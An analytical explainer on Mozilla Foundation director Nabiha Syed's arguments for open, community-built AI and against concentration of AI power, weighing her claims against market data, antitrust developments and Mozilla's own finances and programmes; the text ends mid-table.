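# Nabiha Syed's arguments for open AI and against corporate concentration of AI power

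## Who Nabiha Syed is and what "open" means in AI

Nabiha Syed is an American media lawyer and, since 2024, the executive director of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. She argues that a few companies should not decide how AI works or who gets to build it. She instead favors AI that outsiders can inspect and change, often small enough to run on a local machine, with communities building what they need for themselves.

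She put this most directly in a September 2026 interview with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology initiative that helps social entrepreneurs find money and partners. She said young people hear that the innovators are Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and that everyone else uses what people like them release. Syed wants people to reject that premise before they argue about any particular product. In her view, society cannot "anoint only a few to be the builders".

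### From media law to Mozilla

Syed studied at Yale Law School, where she and a few friends set up a clinic that gave freelance journalists legal help. She then worked in private practice and held a New York Times fellowship in First Amendment law, which protects free speech and the press in the US, before becoming BuzzFeed's first newsroom lawyer. According to Mozilla (2024), she led BuzzFeed's successful defence in the litigation over its publication of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Donald Trump and Russia. She later ran The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology companies, from its launch until its acquisition in 2024.

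The Markup built tools as well as publishing articles. One tool, Blacklight, shows people which hidden trackers a website uses. Syed's favourite example of its work is an investigation of internet prices. Reporters collected more than a million service offers in 45 US cities and found that major providers were offering some of their worst deals to poorer and less white neighbourhoods. The Markup published its method and tools so that residents could check their own streets. According to Syed, some residents of Los Angeles went to the city council, and the city became the first to outlaw discriminatory pricing of internet access.

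Syed uses the story to argue for openness, and it does support her case, but only The Markup was open. The internet providers disclosed nothing, and reporters worked out the pattern from outside, one offer at a time. This suggests that outsiders can audit a closed system if they have enough staff and patience.

In October 2025, Syed told Alix Dunn, host of the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe, that she left journalism to act on problems earlier. Lawyers and reporters, she said, mostly arrive after something has gone wrong, to seek a remedy or work out what happened. Mozilla offered her the chance of "building it upfront". She also thinks that building makes for better advocacy. Many groups call for interoperability (the ability of rival services to work together), but a group that has made a product and hit the problem itself can show exactly where the obstacle lies.

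Syed told Dunn that reducing harm is "necessary but insufficient", and the Foundation still pays fellows to do it. She treats good criticism as a description of a problem that somebody could solve. In her view, an invention that hurts people is unfinished. She objects to dividing the technology world into innovators and naysayers, a division she thinks dominant companies maintain because it flatters them.

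The before-and-after contrast is slightly oversimplified, because law can also act early. Syed concedes that lawyers sometimes sue to prevent harm. In the MIT Solve interview, she also praises product-safety rules, using exploding toasters as her example, because they make manufacturers test products before anyone takes them home. Her position is better read as a claim that people building alternatives have been missing than as a claim that law comes too late.

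### Who speaks for what at Mozilla

Mozilla is a family of organisations whose leaders do not all make the same argument. According to Mozilla's 2025 annual report, the Mozilla Foundation owns and controls the family's companies, and their profits go back to the social mission. The largest is Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox and has earned most of its money from a search agreement with Google. MZLA Technologies makes the Thunderbird email program, Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups, and Mozilla.ai writes tools for developers who work with open-source AI.

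The Foundation owns all this and is also a charity with its own programmes. Syed runs those programmes, which are grants, fellowships, campaigns and the annual Mozilla Festival, or MozFest. She took them over from Mark Surman, who had been executive director for 15 years and stayed on as Mozilla's president. Surman told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with Mark Surman, President of Mozilla*, that he kept responsibility for the whole group's long-term ambitions, including its newer investments, while Syed took over the fellowships, agenda-setting and campaigning. When she was appointed, she took charge of more than 100 staff and a budget of $30 million a year. Surman put the technology business that the non-profit owns at $500 million a year.

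Syed does not run Firefox, although the Foundation owns it. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo is chief executive of the Corporation, and Mozilla describes its organisations as operating with "a significant degree of independence". Syed cites Firefox's switch for turning off AI features as an example of real choice in a product, but the switch is a sister organisation's work.

The division of labour matters more for the arguments. Most of the detailed public case for open-source AI carries other people's names:

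- Surman speaks for the group on policy and markets. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, wrote that middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were quietly building an open alternative to the big laboratories. In 2024 he was also the one who criticised SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, for expecting open-source developers to predict how strangers would use their models.
- Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has taken up the security question. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, contrasted a US government that wants to lock AI away from its enemies with a Chinese one that spreads open models abroad.
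- Enzor-DeMeo speaks for Firefox. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, quotes his warning about "a handful of closed-model companies" controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI model together.

Even the Foundation's own messages are not always Syed's. In September 2026 it put up posters in New York that set Musk and Mark Zuckerberg against little-known technologists from its fellowship programme. The idea is very close to what she told MIT Solve that month, but Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president, explained it in The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026). Similarly, the claim that openness is essential to AI safety, not just compatible with it, comes from Mozilla's institutional statement *Paris AI Action Summit*. Syed's own focus is the narrower and more political question of who gets to build AI and whom the result serves.

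### What Syed has said, in date order

- May 2024: *Why I'm Joining Mozilla as Executive Director*. Syed describes her career as a long engagement with how technology "can uplift or stifle human agency". She wants an internet on its users' terms and not on those of Zuckerberg, Musk or Google's Sundar Pichai. AI comes up only in passing.
- 2024: an essay for Mozilla's annual report. Syed, in *Imagining, co-creating and translating our way to a better tech future*, asks of AI "is it worthy?", meaning worth the water, energy, time and brainpower that a given application uses up.
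- February 2025: an assessment of the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments, technology companies and civil society. Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025) quotes her call for leaders to honour their promises on openness and transparency. The rest of the article runs her views together with Mozilla's. She also joined a live recording of Computer Says Maybe at the summit.
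- 2025: an interview with The Register, a technology news site, about the Foundation's change of direction. In the extracts in Briefly's *Nabiha Syed remakes Mozilla Foundation in AI, Trump era*, she treats generative AI as the successor to the browser and social media, the latest layer between people and the digital world. "AI slop" and surveillance, she says, are reasons to ask again why anyone cares about an open web.
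- 31 October 2025: the conversation with Dunn, Computer Says Maybe's *Unlearning in the AI Era w/ Nabiha Syed at Mozilla Foundation* (2025). Here Syed explains "product-community fit", her test of whether a product serves the community it is for, and attacks the idea that only scale counts as success. She also says OpenAI should have consulted far more people before it released ChatGPT. On chatbots as therapists, she admits to having no answer.
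- November 2025: short remarks at MozFest in Barcelona, which Computer Says Maybe included in an episode about the festival.
- September 2026: the MIT Solve interview. Syed introduces "human-scale AI", the Foundation's name for small, local, open models that communities use to make what they need. She prefers watching a poorly understood technology through "open, auditable systems" to banning it outright. She makes an exception for children who are still learning to form attachments, and would keep them away from chatbots that replace human company.

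MozFest returned to Barcelona in October 2026 under the theme "Wilding". Its organisers complained in an institutional statement of technology that feels "increasingly centralized, extractive, and controlled". Collings, York and colleagues (2026) reproduce the passage in *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*.

Syed's public statements on AI are mostly interviews and short essays, with no policy paper. She has written legal scholarship, including a 2017 essay on fake news and platform governance for the Yale Law Journal's online forum, but it predates the current generation of AI. The essays and the two long interviews set out principles and examples, with few figures and no draft rule on matters such as which models a developer may release. This is normal for the head of a campaigning charity, but anyone who wants to test her claims has to find most of the evidence elsewhere, and the exact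 wording of a remark in a friendly podcast can't be relied on too heavily.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Syed often uses the word "open" without defining it. In AI, it has at least two quite different meanings, and some of her claims depend only on the weaker one.

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, or weights. To train the model, a developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images or sound through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights, the training code and the training data therefore all matter to anyone who wants to use or examine the model.

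With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps all three. Customers send requests and receive answers through Anthropic's product or a paid interface. They can test how Claude behaves, much as The Markup tested internet prices, but cannot look inside it or run it on a disconnected machine. If Anthropic changes its terms or retires a version, customers have to accept the change.

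An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The French company Mistral releases such models, and one has been an option in Firefox's AI panel since September 2026. Downloading the weights gives people more freedom than choosing a model from that panel. They can run the model on their own hardware without sending private material to anyone, train it further on their own examples, and keep a working copy for as long as they like. Researchers can also study the model directly. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, written against proposed US restrictions on open models, emphasizes that anyone, including government evaluators, can examine and test public weights. But the weights don't include a list of what the model was trained on, and the licence may still limit what people do with them.

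Open-source AI has a stricter definition, published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. A system qualifies if its developer releases what others need to use, study, modify and share it, including the training code and detailed information about the training data. The definition does not require the data itself, because some of it, such as medical records, may be illegal to publish. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, goes further and releases the training data for its Olmo language models. Cox, in *Open Source Wins*, singles out the institute's work for praise, although as an IBM executive he is also promoting his own company's open models.

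Suppose a patients' group wants speech recognition that copes with stuttering, a need Syed raised with MIT Solve. If the model is closed, the group can only report the failures and hope the developer fixes them. With open weights, it can collect recordings, train the model further and run the improved version in a clinic without sending patients' voices elsewhere. With an open-source release, it can also find out why the model failed. The original data may have contained hardly any stuttered speech, or a cleaning step may have removed it as noise. If a cleaning step was the cause, the group, or a university with more computers, could remove that step and train the model again.

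Syed's claim that nobody should need a "hyperscaler or a frontier lab" to use AI requires only open weights. (A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon or Microsoft, and a frontier lab is one that trains the most capable models.) Her call for auditable systems requires more. Open weights permit a good deal of auditing, but answering questions about whose work went into a model, or whose speech its makers left out, usually requires the data or a careful account of it. In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026), Surman discussed what meaningful openness requires. Syed has not said which standard of openness she has in mind.

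Neither kind of openness provides the hardware needed to run a model. Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but most community groups would have to rent computers powerful enough to run them, quite possibly from a large cloud company. For the people Syed wants to reach, having a small, local model therefore matters at least as much as having an open one.

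## Syed's case against control of AI by a few companies

Syed has made her case in pieces, mostly in two long interviews eleven months apart. Put in order, the pieces form an argument of five steps:

1. People hear that a few innovators build AI and that everyone else lives downstream of them, the premise Syed rejected in her MIT Solve interview of September 2026.
2. Dominant companies keep alive the division between builders and naysayers because it benefits them, as she told Dunn on Computer Says Maybe in October 2025.
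3. The industry counts only scale as success, and the fastest way to reach scale is through manipulation and lock-in. This too comes from October 2025.
4. Governments believe they are behind on AI, and they learn about it from companies that profit from what they teach (September 2026).
5. Power held by a few people works for a time, then "gets brittle" and often collapses unpleasantly (October 2025).

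The first step is mainly a moral claim. The third and fourth are empirical claims, and some evidence bears on them. Syed offers no evidence for the second or fifth.

### How well the steps hold up

Syed's moral claim is that nobody should only be on the receiving end of a technology that reshapes their life. Market data can't refute this, and it would still apply if the few people in charge were competent and kind. She also says that everyone can build for themselves. That is harder to defend, and she partly withdraws it later in the same interview, saying it is "not fair" to tell someone with four jobs to make technology work for them and that being a builder takes some privilege. So she is defending a right to take part, and her case needs regulation to protect people who never will.

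In the second step, Syed infers that large companies promote the division on purpose because they benefit from it. They may well gain when people treat their critics as "haters", but reporters, politicians and the critics themselves use the same division. The heads of the leading labs also warn about their own technology, which puts them on both sides. Syed can show that the division is false, because between the giants and the protesters she finds small businesses, non-profits and code libraries that volunteers maintain "for love of the game". Her argument loses little if nobody is promoting the division on purpose.

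Syed explains her claim about scale with a mechanism that others can check. Start-ups look for product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want. According to Syed, this encourages founders to isolate a segment of the market and use "sticky patterns" to keep people there. Investors and training programmes such as Y Combinator then reward growth, so even founders who wanted something else come to pursue it. Her best example is Instagram, which used to tell users when they had seen everything new and later introduced endless scrolling. Dunn added an example of lock-in. Salesforce gave charities free contact-management software and began charging years later, once they had come to rely on it. Syed called this "very logical for Salesforce".

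Both examples predate generative AI, whose developers have a further reason to chase scale. Training a leading model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer needs many customers to recover the money, however honestly it treats them. Manipulation might make the problem worse, but removing it would not make frontier labs small. Syed doesn't object to size itself. She accepts that some products built for communities will dominate their markets, and complains only that nobody counts a good local dry cleaner as a success. She also admits that restraint reduces revenue in the short term. Her answer is a bet, in her own word, that as software gets easier to build, customers' trust will become the "moat" that keeps competitors out.

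Syed advises governments to put their "pencils down" and decide what they want before trying to catch up with industry. She also wants officials to remember that a company explaining its technology is seeking profit, though she does not say that the companies are wrong. Accounts of the Paris summit in February 2025 are consistent with her view. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that governments and companies were settling the terms of the AI race behind closed doors. OpenAI executives told Axios, in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), that government leaders meeting them in private cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. However, that is a company's account of what governments think, and neither source establishes that officials learned anything false.

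Some governments also study AI themselves. Ravneet Kaur, who chairs the Competition Commission of India, described its market study of AI at a panel in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026), the study identified risks including lock-in, exclusive agreements and opaque partnerships. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models itself. Step 4 is therefore a reasonable warning but a poor description of governments in general. It could also backfire, because Syed warns officials against rushing into bad legislation before they understand the technology, and a company that wanted no legislation at all would welcome that advice.

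The fifth step is the weakest. Syed supports it with "the lesson of humanity", that the many always beat the money in the end, and a joke about not wanting to "1789" herself. She doesn't say how long this takes or why AI companies should resemble the French monarchy. The analogy is also imperfect, since France had an emperor within 15 years of the revolution.

Mozilla's own history is a closer comparison. It shows that a dominant company can lose its hold on a market, but also that another can take its place. Mozilla says that Microsoft once controlled 95% of browsers and that Firefox helped cut Internet Explorer's share to 55% within a few years. Google's Chrome then took over, and it now has well over half of the market. Syed told MIT Solve that Firefox rejected the idea that people had to go through Netscape Navigator or Internet Explorer. But Firefox grew out of code that Netscape published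 in 1998 while it was losing to Microsoft.

A more modest claim would make Syed's argument stronger. If schools, hospitals and governments all depend on a few suppliers, one supplier's failure or change of terms affects everyone at once. That gives people a reason to want alternatives now, even if the powerful don't always fall.

### The remedies Syed names

Syed's first test of a company is whether it gives people "the choice to leave". Leaving requires data portability, which lets users take their records to another service, and interoperability, which lets them keep in touch with people who stay on the old one, as they can when they change email provider.

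A chatbot's valuable record may be its memory of the user, such as past conversations, preferences and the details of a long project. A better rival could still lose the customer because it would start without that memory. European data-protection law has included a right to portability since 2018, but it covers data that people provided, and regulators have read it as excluding what a company inferred from that data. A chatbot's own summary of somebody's habits could therefore be excluded. Syed hasn't said which data should move, in what format, or who should enforce portability. Even a perfect rule would only help people switch between existing services, and would not give a newcomer the computers to train a competing model.

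Portability is also a useful check on Syed's bet about trust. Customers who stay with a company when they could easily leave probably trust it, but staying is little evidence of trust when they can't leave.

Syed's second remedy is product safety. She credits product liability with the testing that stopped toasters exploding, but this conflates product liability with safety regulation. Safety regulation sets tests that a product must pass before sale. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay when a defect injures someone, which leads to testing indirectly, because testing becomes cheaper than paying damages. The defect may lie in how the company made one item, in the design of the whole line, or in missing warnings. Under strict liability, which American courts developed in cases about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle and a faulty power tool, the injured person need not prove that the manufacturer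 was careless.

This law is hard to apply to AI because courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and because a chatbot's answers vary with the user and the conversation, which makes a defect hard to define. But the law is moving in Syed's direction. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over the suicide of a teenage user. The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

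A rule like this could work against Syed's other aim. A large company can afford lawyers, insurance and a testing department, while a community group adapting an open model probably can't. The European directive partly deals with this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Syed has not said whether she wants such an exemption, or who should pay if an exempt model hurts someone.

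Syed says regulators "need to feel the pressure" from the public and should not hear only from the people who come to their offices. A parent whose child's school introduces an AI curriculum can ask who the partner is, where the children's data goes and how anyone is checking. Syed thinks such questions build the demand for rules. She also credits a Johns Hopkins professor's painstaking work on car accidents for seat belts and children's car seats, an example that suggests public pressure needs evidence to support it.

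### The Firefox off switch

Syed cites Firefox's "AI kill switch" as an example of building choice into a product. Officially called AI Controls, it lets users turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive of Mozilla Corporation in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). After his interviews about bringing AI into Firefox drew an immediate backlash, he sped up work on the switch.

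Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that "almost nobody used" Firefox's option to turn off AI. In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features, more often ones that resembled generative AI than ones such as translation. Firefox had nearly 205 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, by Mozilla's count, so 1% would be about two million people, though that is a tiny share given how loudly people had complained.

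Enzor-DeMeo concludes that people value being able to turn AI off even if they don't do it. He may be right, but the figures would look much the same if most users had never heard of the switch or had left their settings alone. Mozilla has good reason to know how strong that habit is, since Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine because few people change it. Mozilla could learn more about what users want by asking every new user to choose, or by comparing the switch with a version of Firefox where AI starts turned off.

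An off switch lets users choose whether to use AI, but Syed's argument is about who supplies it. Firefox's Smart Window comes closer to addressing this, because users can select the model that powers its AI panel. Downes tried it in September 2026 and found that it remembers what he has been browsing and tailors its answers accordingly. That memory could lock people in as much as any chatbot's, so Syed's portability test applies to Mozilla's product too.

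### Antitrust: Syed's words and Mozilla's requests

Syed talks about "monopolistic acting companies", but she does not appear to have set out an antitrust programme. She does not propose breaking up a company, blocking a merger or restricting a partnership in either long interview. Her 2024 plan for the Foundation covers communications, fundraising, products and community campaigns, but not competition law. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* reports that she discussed competition and investment in AI with the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman in Paris in 2025, but does not record what she said.

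Mozilla has gone much further. In 2024, after Syed's arrival, it published *Stopping Big Tech From Becoming Big AI*, a paper it had commissioned from Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group. They argue that the companies that dominate smartphones, search and online shopping are extending that power into AI. In CounterPunch's *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, they describe these companies as the main owners and suppliers of cloud computing, chips, data and frontier models.

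The paper explains how this might happen more usefully than Syed's interviews do. A cloud company can charge a small AI developer high fees while offering a competing model of its own. An app-store owner can give its own assistant the best position. A large company can also bind a promising start-up to itself through investment and exclusive deals without buying it, and so avoid a merger review. According to Mozilla's summary, the paper recommends that governments stop platforms from giving their own AI products an unfair advantage and widen access to computing power and data. In a companion paper, the data-rights agency AWO asks for cheaper access to closed models for independent researchers, and for legal protection when they find flaws.

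In the United States, Mozilla also supports the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Mozilla has a direct interest in the bill. Its researcher Gemma Petrie explains in *How Challengers Thrive and Competition Survives In Today's Ecosystem* that Firefox reaches customers through the dominant operating systems but also competes with them, and that they can use deceptive design to steer people back to their own browsers. This is good evidence for Syed's claim about manipulation, although it concerns browsers rather than AI.

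### Firefox and Google's money

Critics can fairly ask how independent Mozilla is. In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. The Justice Department then proposed banning such payments. Mozilla campaigns against concentrated power, but it opposed the ban, which would have ended Google's payments to it.

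Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla Corporation's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue. Muhlheim warned that losing this money could start a downward spiral, with deep cuts making Firefox worse and driving users away.

Mozilla replies that a ban would have punished the wrong companies. It points out that independent browsers account for only 1.15% of US search queries, so ending Google's payments to them would do little to reduce its dominance of search. Firefox could not survive without the money, though Apple could. Only three major browser engines (the software that turns code into a visible page) remain, and Mozilla's Gecko is the only alternative to Google's Chromium that runs across different makers' devices. Laura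 Chambers, then Mozilla's chief executive, told the department that "they can't solve one problem by creating another", in a statement carried by MLex.

Mehta largely accepted the point about harm. In September 2025 he allowed Google to keep paying for default placement, banned exclusive contracts, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He later limited default deals to one year. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026.

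The ruling makes Mozilla's position look reasonable, but Mozilla still depends on Google's money. Syed tells governments to weigh what companies say against their interest in profit, and the same caution applies to Mozilla when it explains why Google should keep paying it. Mozilla's conflict of interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and 1.15% is small regardless of who cites it. The episode is more damaging to the hope that an alternative can support itself, because after more than 20 years the best-known open challenger in browsers is still funded largely by the company it challenges.

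Syed has not addressed this directly. When Dunn asked her where the money comes from, she spoke about the Foundation's philanthropy and described donors who had grown rich during the past 20 years of technology and now wondered whether they were Dr Frankenstein. These donations may diversify the income, but much of it still comes from the industry she wants to change.

### Is the AI market really concentrated?

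A defender of the industry could say that Syed is describing a monopoly that doesn't exist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others compete fiercely, and customers do switch. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 how businesses divided their spending on access to language models:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
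| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years, which is hard to reconcile with an unassailable monopoly. In the search case, Mehta similarly treated generative AI as a new competitive threat to Google, and he gave this as one of his reasons for restraint.

The leading companies change, but three companies still took 88% of the spending. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives large companies extra weight. These three companies alone bring the total to about 2,770. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

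Data conflict on whether open models are gaining share. Surman, writing in Fortune (2026), cites a study by the investor a16z and OpenRouter in which open models grew from 1–2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models, so its customers are unusually willing to try different ones. Menlo found that open models fell from 19% to 11% of business use in 2025, and its figures probably better reflect what large companies do. Neither study counts models that people download and run on their own machines, which is the use Syed cares about most.

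The evidence of concentration is stronger among the companies that supply the labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips. At a 2024 workshop co-hosted by the Department of Justice, speakers discussed the lack of competition in hardware and how open weights could help competition between models.

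Suppliers and labs also own parts of one another:

- Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the lab's restructuring in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of its cloud services.
- Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by then and was a major supplier of its computing power.
- Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, sold it chips and competed with it through Gemini.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that such partnerships required labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They warned that these terms could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers. By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI was also buying from Amazon, and Anthropic from Microsoft, so a leading lab can make suppliers compete for its business. A small lab has much less bargaining power. Storyboard18, citing PitchBook, reported that OpenAI had raised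 more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion, while Mozilla Ventures began with $35 million.

So "monopolistic" is too strong a word for the models, but more accurate for what they run on. The first step of Syed's argument holds either way, because her complaint is about who gets to decide. Three companies competing hard can lower prices and improve their products while everyone else still has to live with their decisions. Competition may even worsen the problem in her third step, if each company fears that restraint will lose it users to the other two. Antitrust enforcement could increase the number of large companies without giving a patients' group or a school any more say, which is why Syed puts so much effort into helping people build for themselves.

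## Open and small-scale AI as the alternative

Syed thinks open models already give people the means to build for themselves. She expects openness to give them access to AI without going through a large company, let outsiders inspect systems that nobody fully understands, and let communities change what doesn't work. She told MIT Solve that openness brings "the ability to remedy, to pivot, to learn, to iterate".

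Syed compares using ChatGPT for everything to "using a crane to pick up a pencil". The comparison fits plenty of jobs. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Krikorian describes East African farmers who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the whole model fits on the handset. A chatbot in a distant data centre would be no use to them. For most office work, though, a large model is already available, and someone who wants a letter rewritten loses little by using a far larger model than the job needs. A small local model may save energy and protect privacy, but someone has to choose it, set it up and keep it working.

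### How far the Firefox comparison goes

Syed compares human-scale AI with Firefox's challenge to Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. The comparison fits people's habits, since many now hear "AI" and think of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, much as they once thought Internet Explorer was the internet. Community projects also start from weights that a company such as Mistral has released, much as Firefox started from Netscape's code.

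The comparison with Firefox fails on cost. Anyone with an ordinary computer could alter Firefox, and another copy cost almost nothing. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that training a modern model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that running it for many people takes more chips for as long as they use it. Developers could keep building on Netscape's code after Netscape had lost, but if the company behind an open-weight model stops releasing new ones, few of its users could afford to train a successor, though they could keep and adapt the old version.

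Syed quoted an old open-source saying to Dunn on Computer Says Maybe, that with many eyes "all bugs are shallow". With AI models, many eyes help more with finding faults than with fixing them. A programmer can find the faulty line in a browser's code, correct it and send the correction to everyone, whereas no single line in a model's weights makes it mishear a stutter. People can train the model further on better examples, but they then have to check that they haven't broken something else.

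### The internet-pricing study

Syed's best-documented example of openness is a study of internet prices, not AI, that The Markup did while she ran the newsroom. AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink each let customers enter an address online to see what they could buy. According to The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), reporters wrote software that made 1.6 million of these queries, sampling a tenth of the addresses they had for each small census area. They collected about 1.15 million offers and matched them with local figures on income and race. For 22 cities, they also used 1930s maps that marked some neighbourhoods as "hazardous" for mortgage lending.

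Within a city, each company charged the same basic price for very different speeds. CenturyLink charged $50 a month for anything from 0.5 to 200 megabits per second. Where speeds differed, poorer areas got a disproportionate share of the slow offers in 92% of cities, and less white areas did in 66%. Neighbourhoods formerly rated "hazardous" did worse in all 22 cities with maps. The providers had blamed business factors such as competition and customer take-up, but the pattern remained in the vast majority of cities when the reporters adjusted for both.

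The Markup published its data, and so many officials, campaigners, teachers and local newsrooms asked how to repeat the work that it produced a guide for people who can't code. *Slow Internet?* (2023) has readers draw a random sample of at least 400 addresses, look up each one by hand and enter the offers in a spreadsheet that adds the census data. The work is tedious, but at one to two hours per 100 addresses, a sample of 400 takes four to eight hours, which a small group could share over a weekend. OpenNews reported that Fresh Supply, a Chicago youth group, used the guide.

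In January 2024 the Los Angeles city council voted 13–0 for a motion against "digital discrimination". The Markup's *Los Angeles Becomes First U.S. City to Outlaw Digital Discrimination* (2024) explains that the motion let residents complain to the city's civil rights department, which would investigate. A coalition of 70 non-profits had pressed for strong enforcement, citing The Markup's study and another by the California Community Foundation, whose researchers checked just 165 addresses by hand. Syed's short account leaves out how much organising this took. The coalition relied on professionals' published findings, and it is unclear whether any resident had repeated The Markup's study.

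The rule is also weakened by the definition of discrimination that the council asked officials to consider. Under that definition, used by the Federal Communications Commission, the national regulator, a policy could be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the company intended. *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that a federal appeals court threw out the regulator's rules in May 2026, partly because of that standard. The judgment applied only to the federal rules, but it makes the definition risky for the city to rely on, and the providers have always denied intending to discriminate. The city department, LA Civil Rights (2025), announced nearly $230,000 in penalties for discrimination in commerce, education, employment and housing since July 2024, but that total doesn't establish that any internet provider has paid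 any of them.

Publishing the method let residents prove that the service on their street was worse, but they couldn't improve it themselves and had to rely on a coalition, a council and a court. People can sometimes improve an open AI model themselves, and the Foundation is paying people to try.

### What the Foundation funds

The Mozilla Foundation launched an incubator in November 2025 for projects that have a working prototype but no secure way to continue. The Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) lists the first four. An American team tracks methane leaks with satellite data, a French one measures the carbon footprint of software, an Argentine one helps communities expose bias in language models, and a Paraguayan one forecasts air quality in Asunción. The teams receive grants, coaching and introductions to other funders, and must publicly share what they learn.

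The second cohort, Democracy x AI, has ten projects. The Foundation offered each of them $50,000, too little to employ one experienced software engineer in New York for a year, and promised two finalists another $250,000 each, for a total of $1 million. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries. Fewer than one in a hundred succeeded, but evidently many people want to build such projects.

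Syed told MIT Solve in September 2026 that the next cohort would be for human-scale AI. She gave no grant size, number of projects or starting date. A similar, earlier Mozilla accelerator offered up to $100,000 to each of 14 projects for open-source AI that could run on phones, laptops and private clouds (Tech Brew, 2024). Counting how many of those 14 still have users would be a fair first test of the new cohort's premise.

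Syed wants people to associate the Mozilla Foundation with product-community fit in ten years. She told Dunn that builders should start by asking a community what it wants, keep asking, and judge the product by whether it serves those people. A tool with a hundred users can be enough, as can one maintained by a single volunteer. The Foundation uses the term slightly differently on its incubator page, where it means finding the "users, contributors, mentors, and funders" who will sustain a project.

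A project can satisfy one of these two meanings without the other. A hundred people with a rare speech disorder might depend on a tool and have no money to maintain it, while a fashionable project might attract funders before it has helped anyone. With product-market fit, builders at least get a crude warning, because dissatisfied customers stop paying. When a foundation pays and a community uses the product, builders need some other warning, and Syed didn't suggest one in either long interview.

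The Foundation has published little evidence of results. It said at the launch that developers in several countries were already reusing the French team's toolkit, but this was before the incubator could have had any effect. Its Democracy x AI page lists early lessons, such as that AI should inform people's decisions and not replace them, but reports no outcomes. The programme is young and the Foundation calls it experimental, so the lack of results doesn't yet count against it.

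### Consent and payment for data

Mozilla Data Collective, a company the Foundation spun out, runs a marketplace for AI training data. Gillin (2026), in *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*, traces the idea partly to Common Voice, a public collection of speech from more than half a million people. As generative AI spread, some of the communities behind the recordings began to ask who benefited from them. In the Collective's marketplace, which opened in November 2025, contributors set the terms. They can let anyone use their data, require credit, allow only research or teaching, restrict use to certain places, or charge for it. Syed says creators should get fair market value and buyers should get an assurance that nobody stole the data. Her example is a collection of Mandarin speech by people who stutter.

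This gives contributors more control but makes the data less open. The Open Source Initiative's software rules forbid licences that rule out a field of use, so a collection reserved for teaching would not meet that standard. OpenAI can also afford a licence more easily than a patients' group can, so a fair price for the speaker could widen the gap between large and small builders unless contributors charge them different amounts. The Collective cannot stop a company from scraping similar material elsewhere for free. Syed gave MIT Solve no figures for sales or contributors' earnings.

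### Are open models good enough?

Syed says the ingredients for her alternative exist today. The fullest figures on this come from Mozilla's September report. Mozilla would like her claim to be true, but outside groups supplied the main measurements. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and Epoch AI, a research group, each combine many tests into a single index. "Open" here means open-weight. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

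| Measure, 1 September 2026 | Open-weight models compared with the best closed model |
|---|---|
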